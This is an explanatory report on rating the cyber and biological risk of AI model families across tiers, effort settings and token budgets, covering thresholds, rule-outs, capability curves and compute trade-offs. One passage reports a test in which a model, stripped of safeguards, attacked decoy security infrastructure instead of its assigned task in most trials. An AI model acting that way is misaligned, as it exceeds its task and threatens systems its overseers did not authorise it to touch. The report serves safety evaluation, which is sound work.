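# Rating the risk of a model family across its sizes and reasoning-effort settings

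## Model families, reasoning effort and risk ratings

AI developers now sell a generation of models as a family, whose members differ in size, speed and price. OpenAI released one such family, GPT-5.6, to the public on 9 July 2026. It has three members: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Users can also choose how much reasoning each model does before it answers. Before a release, OpenAI and its main competitors judge whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by breaking into well-defended computer systems or making a biological weapon. They base that judgement on tests of particular combinations of model and setting, usually the strongest, but the public uses many others. Rating a family means deciding what those tests show about the untested combinations.

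### Tiers, tokens and effort

Each member of a family is a *tier*, with its own weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training) and therefore its own speed, price and maximum ability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced a naming scheme in which the number marks the generation and the name marks the tier, and tiers can advance separately. By November 2026 the tiers had different version numbers, and OpenAI's guide to reasoning models pointed developers to GPT-6.2 Astra for most work, GPT-6.1 Terra for lower cost and GPT-6 Luna for the lowest cost. Anthropic's Claude models come in Sonnet, Opus and Mythos classes. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as its best Sonnet-class model but no advance on the more capable Opus and Mythos classes.

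Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and developers charge by the token. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists prices for Sol of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Terra costs half as much per token, and Luna costs a fifth as much, at $1 and $6.

A reasoning model writes reasoning tokens before its visible answer, using them to break the problem down and try several approaches. Users of OpenAI's programming interface never see these tokens but pay for them as output, and a single answer can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The *reasoning effort* setting guides how much of this thinking a model does. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists six settings for GPT-5.6: none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max. At any level, the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on hard ones,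 so two runs at "high" can differ a good deal in length and cost.

A *token budget* is a hard limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. A run that hits OpenAI's output limit stops, sometimes before the model has produced any visible answer. A tester who combines max effort with a small budget may therefore record a failure that the budget caused.

*Inference compute*, also called test-time compute, is the computation a model uses when it runs rather than during training. It grows with the number of tokens and the size of the model that produces them. A model can use more of it serially or in parallel. Serial use extends one line of reasoning, with each step building on the last. The max setting works this way, giving the model more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise. Parallel use runs several attempts or agents at once, then combines their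 results or picks among them. GPT-5.6's "ultra" mode works this way, coordinating four agents by default, each on part of the job. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find and reproduce flaws in large JavaScript engines, Sol scored 71.2% alone and 74.3% in ultra mode. GPT-5.6 also has a "pro" mode, which puts more work into a request before returning one answer. Developers can combine it with any tier and any effort setting. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article on the release of Claude Fable 5, lists five effort levels and parallel subagents for that model too.

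A *configuration* is a tier together with its effort setting, tools, token budget and safeguards. Users and testers both work with configurations. The definition includes safeguards because they change what a user can get out of the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the pair as "two configurations" of one model. Fable is the version for general use, with additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

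The *top configuration* is the one that evaluators expect to be the most capable in the domain they are rating, so it can differ between domains. Sol beats Terra on nearly every test in OpenAI's launch tables, but Terra scored 14.5% and Sol 9.69% on NanoGPT, one of the company's measures of skill at AI research.

### Thresholds and ratings

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

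OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines a model with High cybersecurity capability as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use in practice. A model meets the much higher threshold for Critical if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

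Anthropic's main misuse thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons and CB-2 to the synthesis of novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, describes a CB-1 model as one that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-2 model as one that lets a well-resourced team replace the "extremely specialized expertise" required for a novel weapon. OpenAI makes much the same distinction in biology, where High concerns novices and known threats and Critical concerns experts and novel threats. Anthropic (2026) revised its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May.

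Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, uses the term Critical Capability Level. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the relevant levels are "Cyber uplift level 1" and "CBRN uplift level 1", the latter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches either level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The April 2026 version also introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm. Google's definitions describe consequences, so applying them takes more estimation than applying OpenAI's cyber definitions, which describe feats that a tester can watch a model attempt.

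A *rating* is the judgement that a model or configuration does or does not reach a threshold, and it does not rest on any single score. For biology, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" for each test. On TroubleshootingBench, where models must find and fix errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, this threshold is 36.4%, the 80th percentile score among the experts who took the test. Sol scored 48.0%. Results on three of the four tests for High capability were above their indicative thresholds, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to tell strong models apart. It still treated the models as High as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

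A *rule-out* is a finding that a model does not reach a threshold. It is harder to establish than the opposite finding, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown the ability, while one that fails may lack it or may have had the wrong tools or too little time. *Elicitation* is the work an evaluator does to reduce that uncertainty, by supplying better tools and prompts, further training or a larger budget. OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities", since more elicitation could bring out behaviour that its tests did not. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the tester draws several answers and keeps the best, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Effort settings add another way to underestimate a model, which is one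 reason to plot a capability curve, with performance measured across levels of effort, instead of reporting a single score.

### Capability, propensity and risk

*Propensity* is how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it is able to do. A model can be more dangerous than another in capability but less dangerous in propensity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an example. Astra, a more capable successor to Sol, is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from an exploit-writing benchmark and added decoys, which were surrounding security infrastructure that a model could try to compromise instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

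Risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm. It depends on the model's capability and propensity, and on who can use it, at what price and with which safeguards. Under its framework, Google considers the scope of a deployment, the strength of its protections and what other public models already offer. OpenAI separates two pathways to cyber harm: a malicious person using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions of its own. Propensity most directly affects the second pathway.

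Within a family, these factors do not all rise and fall together. When GPT-5.6 launched, free users of OpenAI's work and coding products could not use Sol, but they could run the weaker Terra at max, the highest effort setting. Ultra required a paid plan. Someone paying by the token could buy five times as much text from Luna as from Sol for the same money and use it for repeated attempts. OpenAI also matches its safeguards to each model's capabilities, so a less capable tier may have weaker safeguards. The riskiest configuration could well be a cheap one for a harm that all three models can enable, though Sol carries the risk for harms that only it can enable.

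### Why evaluators do not test everything

Leave out the "none" setting, and GPT-5.6 has three tiers, five levels of effort and two modes, standard and pro:

3 × 5 × 2 = 30 configurations.

Including "none", there are 36 configurations. Ultra adds more because the number of agents can vary (OpenAI published results for four and for sixteen). Different tools, safeguards and token budgets also add more.

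Thorough testing of even one configuration is slow. To rule out Critical for Sol, OpenAI ran research campaigns lasting several days against widely used, hardened software, including browsers, with large amounts of inference compute. Sol found real flaws and built parts of exploits, but never a complete working one. Astra took longer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for that model, as *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reported on the 11th. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, after further evaluations and expert assessments. Confirmation therefore took three weeks for one model in one domain, in addition to the testing before the announcement, although OpenAI was also strengthening safeguards in that time.

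Testing thirty configurations one after another, at three weeks each, would take ninety weeks. Several teams could test in parallel, and Luna at low effort needs much less scrutiny than Sol in ultra mode. Still, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 only about four months after it launched GPT-5.6. "No evaluation can represent every product configuration," OpenAI wrote when it previewed the family.

### Two inferences from the top configuration

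A practical approach is to test the top configuration thoroughly and use the results to draw conclusions about the others. Let c(x) be the true capability of a configuration x in some domain, t the top configuration, and T the threshold. If t is the most capable configuration in that domain, then c(x) ≤ c(t) for every x in the family.

If the top configuration falls below the threshold, every other configuration does too, since c(x) ≤ c(t) < T. OpenAI reasoned this way when it extended Sol's Critical rule-out to Terra and Luna, on the grounds that both are smaller and did worse on proxy tests such as a set of hacking puzzles. The reasoning is valid, but its premises may be false. If elicitation was weak, the measured score can fall below T even if the true capability, c(t), does not. The tested configuration may also not be the top one. Larger tiers usually beat smaller ones at equal effort,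 and more effort usually helps any tier, but these patterns don't establish whether Luna at max effort with sixteen agents is more capable than Sol at medium effort with one. An evaluator who had tested only that Sol configuration could not assume that the others are no more capable.

If the top configuration reaches the threshold, so that c(t) ≥ T, knowing that c(x) ≤ c(t) no longer helps to rate a lower configuration x, because c(x) can lie on either side of T. OpenAI gave all three GPT-5.6 tiers a High rating in biology and in cybersecurity. Its flagships had received that rating before, but smaller members of a family had not, in any category. A lower tier needs evidence of its own. Without it, the developer can treat the whole family as dangerous, in which case the extra safeguards will block or delay some legitimate work, or it can leave the lower tiers unrated and risk releasing one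 that reaches the threshold.

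## How measured capability depends on inference compute

A developer can clear a whole model family by testing its top configuration only if the test shows that configuration's full capability. A test that stops at 5 million tokens can't distinguish a model that needs 30 million to break into a company's network from one that could never break in, because both will fail.

To check whether the token budget is limiting a model's score, an evaluator can let the model run for much longer and plot the share of tasks it solves against the number of tokens allowed per attempt. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If the curve has flattened, more tokens would probably not help in that set-up, although better tools still might.

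Readers usually can't place published scores on such a curve. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 42 stated no token limit and 57 stated no cost limit.

### Experiments with larger budgets

Much of the evidence on capability curves comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and employs McFadyen and colleagues. It reported its first results in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security firm Irregular each tested models on a set of its own hacking tasks, with much higher limits on tokens or turns than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and reads the result.

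Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely changed results, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They and their predecessors solved about 8% of AISI's tasks (about six, if that share holds across the full suite of 71) only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled.

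In June, McFadyen and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, testing six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The models were three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They added AISI's earlier data on two cyber benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven. The new runs all used a fixed, high effort setting, so the experiment shows the effect of budget, not of effort.

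In a deliberately simple set-up, each model worked in a loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result, with a total budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, which is called *context compaction*. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a second model ended the run if three answers in a row were equivalent. In half the runs the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved. With five runs per task in each condition, the design comes to nearly 24,000 runs.

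The table gives the average gain between the largest budget in normal use and the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
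| TerminalBench 2.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks appear to benefit little only because some evaluators already use large budgets for them. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the same two benchmarks from a lower starting point and reported a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On TerminalBench, then, most of the improvement comes before 7.3 million tokens. Usual budgets start at about 1 million tokens for TerminalBench and about 500,000 for SWE-Bench Pro, so two evaluators could both follow normal practice and publish quite different scores for the same model.

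On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens and did not improve with hundreds of times more. By contrast, all ten models with data on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at the end of their budgets. The two that had stopped improving were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

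All these curves somewhat overstate capability because McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best answer, even when the model had no way to identify which answer that was. Counting only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Extra tokens helped newer models more than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues attributed this mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and doing so more consistently, and less to their using fewer tokens per task. A small budget therefore tends to hide the difference between a strong model and a weak one. AISI compared generations, not tiers of one family, but a small budget could hide differences between tiers too. An evaluator who tests a flagship and a cheaper model from the same family with 1 million tokens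 each could find them close even if the flagship would do better with more tokens.

AISI expresses the effect as a *time horizon*, the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a model completes with a given probability, here 80%. For the best models, AISI's estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

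The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With a 60% steeper trend, it would double about every 2.9 months. A developer that relies on small budgets to predict when its next model family will reach a threshold may therefore predict too late a date.

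The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it comes from extending a fitted curve past the longest task in the suite. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put that task at 12 hours and counted only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI also wrote in May that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its exact size at the frontier remains uncertain.

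Why should longer tasks need larger budgets? AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from the research nonprofit METR, and found the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each one. Plotted against the time a skilled human needs, these minimums roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b, where b is about 0.7 to 1.0.

The constant a sets the overall level. With b = 1, a task that takes a human twice as long takes twice as many tokens; with b = 0.7, it takes about 1.6 times as many. Across this range of b, a task ten times as long takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which often matter most for a dangerous-capability rating. For example, The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

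AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. This is steeper than its own fitted exponents. Even with b = 1, a 40-hour task needs only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so a few million tokens would become a few hundred million, not billions. Individual tasks also fall far from the fitted line. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, though each would take an expert over eight hours. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the token cap.

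### A worked example

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt and gains 5 points with each doubling of the budget. With B in millions of tokens, its curve is

s(B) = 20 + 5 × log2(B).

Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens takes about 3.3 doublings, which adds 16.6 points and brings the score to 37%. Going from 1 million to 50 million takes about 5.6 doublings and brings the score to 48%.

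Now suppose the developer has chosen 40% as the indicative threshold for this test, the score at which it starts to treat the model as dangerous. The model needs 20 more points than it had at the start. That is four doublings, so it crosses at

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 million tokens.

An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would report 37% and might conclude that the model was below the threshold, while one who continued to 50 million would report 48% and conclude that the same weights had reached it. These numbers are invented, but the size of the effect is realistic. AISI wrote in March that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The extra tokens would not cost much, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

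If the straight line continued at 5 points per doubling, this model would reach 100% after sixteen doublings, at about 66 billion tokens, but any real curve would flatten before then. A model trained with more compute scores higher at any given inference budget, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, so one tier's curve can't be used for another tier.

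### Repeated attempts

Instead of one long run, an attacker can pay for many short ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 5% and k = 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Repeated attempts help only if the person can tell which one worked. A hacker can, because an exploit either opens the system or fails, and a failed attempt may use only tokens, or it may risk alerting the defenders. Someone with twenty different recipes for a dangerous chemical, only one of them correct, has a 5% chance of picking the right one at random, and trying them all takes materials, laboratory time and luck. Majority voting, which selects the model's most common answer, helps only if the right answer comes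 up more often than any single wrong one. In a July 2026 review of capability measures, METR (2026) cites a finding by Bradley Brown and colleagues that, on tasks with no automatic check, majority voting and scoring by another model both stopped helping after several hundred samples.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every task. If the model instead always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, its average is still 5%, but twenty attempts don't raise it. Real results lie between these two cases. AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, went from solving nearly 0% of problems to over 15% with a thousand tries per problem and over 30% with a million, according to figures from Kapoor and colleagues that METR quotes. If every problem had been equally hard, a system that solved 15% after a thousand tries would have solved nearly all of them after a million. Evaluators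 should therefore apply the formula to each task and average the results, rather than apply it to the average success rate.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks it added between 3 and 6 points. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, since a short run could end before the model had made progress. The big gains came on medical and academic questions, where a real user would struggle to pick the right answer out of ten. For hacking and software tasks, a long run is often the better use of tokens, and repeated attempts help most once each has enough tokens to finish the task.

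### Choosing a budget

The right token budget depends on what the test is for. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress, because a fixed cap lets it compare models over time and keeps the newest ones from solving nearly every task. The same cap would be a bad choice for ruling out a capability because, as AISI acknowledges, it understates what models can do.

The cleanest solution is to raise the budget until the curve goes flat. METR calls this score at a "practical plateau" and points out that it has no definite value if the curve never levels off. McFadyen and colleagues used a numerical test for it. They took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it to points per tenfold increase:

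g = (s(cap) − s(cap/2)) / log10(2).

They counted growth as weak if g was below 1. The model in the worked example gains 5 points per doubling, which gives g = 16.6, so it is far from a plateau. For growth to count as weak, the last doubling must add less than about 0.3 points. In a suite of 71 tasks with five runs each, that is about one more successful run out of 355. Chance alone could move a model across this threshold, so a careful evaluator would want to see the curve stay flat over several doublings.

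A curve can also flatten because of how the test is run. In the FrontierMath runs without feedback, 94% ended because the model kept repeating an answer and 6% because it ran out of tokens. Those models might have got further if prompted to try a different approach. Limits on turns or time can produce a false plateau too.

Older models are a poor guide to how much inference compute a newer model can use before it stops improving. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 stopped improving once they had used as much compute on a task as they had used per task in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that point, though perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind they are testing, because developers rarely disclose how much compute a model used per task in training. Tillman therefore expects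 dangerous-capability evaluations to become much harder.

If the curve is still rising, the evaluator has to consider how much an attacker would spend. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) put the usual budget for safety evaluations below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both Astra models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and any attacker could afford that. However, AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

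The threshold determines which attacker to assume. A few hundred or a few thousand dollars is a reasonable budget if the threshold concerns novices, as OpenAI's High level in biology does, but the evaluator must assume far more if it concerns a well-resourced team. The budget should also cover repeated attempts. At $10 a run, $1,000 buys a hundred runs, which give a model that succeeds 5% of the time on a task it can check a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Irregular also proposes tracking cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that work. Because token prices keep falling, an amount of inference that only a company could afford at a model's release may be affordable for an individual a year later.

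Nobody will spend $10 million testing every model, so evaluators must use cheaper runs to forecast what the richest attackers could do with a model. Both the Stanford slides and Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, call for safety evaluations to account for heavy inference use. In the worked example, runs at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens would score 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. With tokens on a log scale, a straight line through those points correctly predicts 40% at 16 million. AISI is working on such forecasts but lists their reliability as an open question.

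Some evidence suggests that a straight-line forecast will usually be too high. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agents on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured the quality of their solutions with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Drawing ten times as many independent samples and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points, because the larger batch is ten times as likely as the smaller one to contain the best sample overall. The agents kept improving, but at a slowing rate, and at the largest budgets each gained less than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, averaged over the four benchmarks. For a rule-out, erring high is safer, because a straight-line forecast that stays below the threshold is probably an overestimate.

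Forecasts can also be too low when success comes all at once. An evaluator who recorded only complete solutions of The Last Ones, at budgets up to 20 million tokens, would see no successes and would predict none at a larger budget. AISI avoids this by counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes, a measure that starts rising long before the first full success. Giving partial credit in this way matters much more to a forecast than the choice of formula.

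*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each of a small set of queries is to produce a harmful response, then uses the highest of those probabilities to forecast what would happen over a far larger number of queries. This method accounts for how many queries people make, not how long a model works on each one, so it could complement a capability curve but not replace it.

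### Cost, small samples and weak feedback

An obvious objection to this much testing is the expense. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model. It also cites a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the set-up. Testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time before releases (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

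For hacking tasks at AISI's prices, the sums are still modest. Running 71 tasks five times each at $10 a run costs

71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550

for one configuration. All thirty configurations of GPT-5.6 would come to about $106,500 at the same price, and the cheaper tiers should cost less. That is little for a large developer, though not for a university group. The harder tests are where costs climb, since some now need hundreds of millions of tokens per evaluation or more, along with staff to build the simulated networks and read the results.

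Evaluators can also stop repeating tests whose outcome is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an open-source tool that ends the repeats once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without altering the scores. However, it doesn't shorten individual long runs. It also needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, which is where precision may matter most in a dangerous-capability test.

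Small samples are a more serious problem than money. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath comes from twelve problems, and it varied so much between models that the paper reports it as plus or minus 11.0. The Last Ones is a single task. Five runs per task are enough to show that larger budgets help, but too few to rule out a low success rate. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of failing all five. An evaluator needs 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. A hundred runs at a tiny budget can't replace these, because they would only measure the failure rate at that budget.

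Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, raises a different doubt about rising time horizons. If the cost of running models grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete, part of the apparent progress comes from heavier spending. AISI's frontier figures show this pattern, with 20 times the tokens for a horizon about 7 times as long. This matters less for a risk rating than for the question of whether AI will replace workers cheaply, because an attacker needs the model only to be affordable, not to become more efficient, and $10 is little to pay for work that would take an expert 14 hours.

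Finally, extra tokens help much less where a model can't find out whether it is right, as in AISI's example of HealthBench. But a check on the final answer doesn't always make extra tokens useful. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents that trained other models, scoring the agents by how well those models did. Extra tokens brought clear gains on easier benchmarks. On the hardest, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million more tokens produced one additional correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents kept refining their initial strategy and did not switch to a better one.

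Extra inference compute probably helps less in biology than in hacking, because a model gets no feedback while it writes laboratory advice, and the person following that advice may wait days to learn whether a step worked. A moderate budget may therefore be enough to rule out a dangerous capability in biology. However, none of AISI's seven benchmarks tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, and some questions on Humanity's Last Exam benefit from far more tokens than usual, even without tools or automatic checks. A developer who wants to stop at a moderate budget needs evidence from its own biology tests that scores no longer rise with more compute.

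## How much extra inference compute lets a smaller model match a larger one

More inference compute raises a model's score, so a cheap tier at high effort may match the flagship at low effort. Some programmers already assume this. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, advises them to ignore every Sol setting below high and run Luna at higher effort instead. Osmani quotes this advice and treats it as a starting point for people's own tests. The same trade exists in hacking, where OpenAI found that Sol, Terra and Luna all improved strongly on ExploitGym, a benchmark from UC Berkeley, as they reasoned for longer.

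### Cheap tiers against flagships

The most direct comparison is Meta's *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), which tested 22 models on 820 problems, running many of the models at several effort levels. The problems need little specialist knowledge but combine several kinds of reasoning. In one, the model must say which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

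Scores estimate ability on a scale from about −1.7 for the weakest model to 1.6 for the strongest, and gaps below 0.1 may be noise.

| Cheaper model at high effort | Score | Larger model at low effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.02 | GPT-5.4 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.03 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.03 |

Sonnet at high effort also beat Opus at medium (0.76), though not at high (1.06). But the two models were already level at low effort, so Sonnet had no gap to close. GPT-5.4 Mini started 1.36 behind GPT-5.4, and raising its effort from low to high recovered 0.74 of that, a little over half. Flash-Lite recovered slightly less than half of its gap. Whether more effort can make up for smaller size depends on the initial gap between the tiers, which an evaluator can't tell from their names.

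### The estimated exchange rate

In August 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimated that a tenfold cut in training compute can be offset by using about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much inference compute. The institute's technical governance team wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but the estimate is Ruiloba Portilla's own and not the team's.

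The scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and the training compute figures come from the research group Epoch AI. Ruiloba Portilla sorted models into bands by training compute, each spanning about a threefold range, and sorted their runs into eight bands by output tokens. Ruiloba Portilla then averaged the ten best scores for each combination of training band and token band, which gave one curve per training band. The exchange rate is the distance between two of these curves at a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models with more training compute reached that score with 111,300 output tokens, while those with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million.

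The ratio of those two figures is 14.4, or 10^1.16, not 10^1.4, so it is safer to read the result as a range from 14 to 25. The result could shift further because outsiders estimated the training compute of most closed models. The curves also mix models from different developers and years, so part of the gap between bands may reflect better training methods rather than more training. On a test of reasoning over long documents, a similar gap in training took about 10 times as much inference compute to close.

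Ruiloba Portilla considers the figure consistent with an older rule of thumb. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, studied five techniques, including chain-of-thought reasoning and repeated sampling. They concluded that each could reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of 10 while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. With repeated sampling and a filter to select good answers, reducing training compute by a factor of 10 required 10^1.5, or 32, times as much inference compute. Combining techniques could extend the trade to a factor of 100 or 1,000.

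Toby Ord estimates in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the training compute. His range is based partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it adds little independent support.

### Tokens, operations and money

Ruiloba Portilla counted output tokens, whereas Villalobos and Atkinson counted computation. These measures differ because a smaller model does less computation per token. A model with N parameters (weights) performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token during inference and about 6N per token during training. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, this proportionality holds only for short contexts. With longer contexts, the model also uses compute to relate each new token to the earlier text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak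 and Varshney, 2025) accounts for this with a second term that grows with context length.

Training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens. A developer who wants to spend a tenth as much on a cheaper tier can shrink N, D or both. If both shrink equally, the tier is √10, or about 3.2, times smaller than the flagship. Using 25 times the tokens then takes

25 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 8 times the operations.

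If D stays the same, the tier is a tenth of the size and needs only 2.5 times the operations. At the same exchange rate, a tier with a third of the flagship's training compute needs 3^1.4, or about 4.7, times the tokens. The table shows the results for both readings of the exchange rate.

| Training compute of the cheaper tier | Tokens needed | Operations, if size and data both shrink | Operations, if only size shrinks |
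|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 14 to 25 times | 4.5 to 7.9 times | 1.4 to 2.5 times |
| One third | 3.6 to 4.7 times | 2.1 to 2.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |

Measured in operations, the smaller model's disadvantage is therefore much less than the headline figure suggests. The 2023 rule was about operations, so the agreement with it is less close than it appears.

In some model families, the smaller model saves little compute per token because the models use only part of their weights for each token. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses 5.1 billion parameters per token against the smaller model's 3.6 billion. Each of the smaller model's tokens therefore takes only about 30% less compute. At the 1.4 rate, the smaller model would need 22 times the tokens and 15 times the operations to match the larger one.

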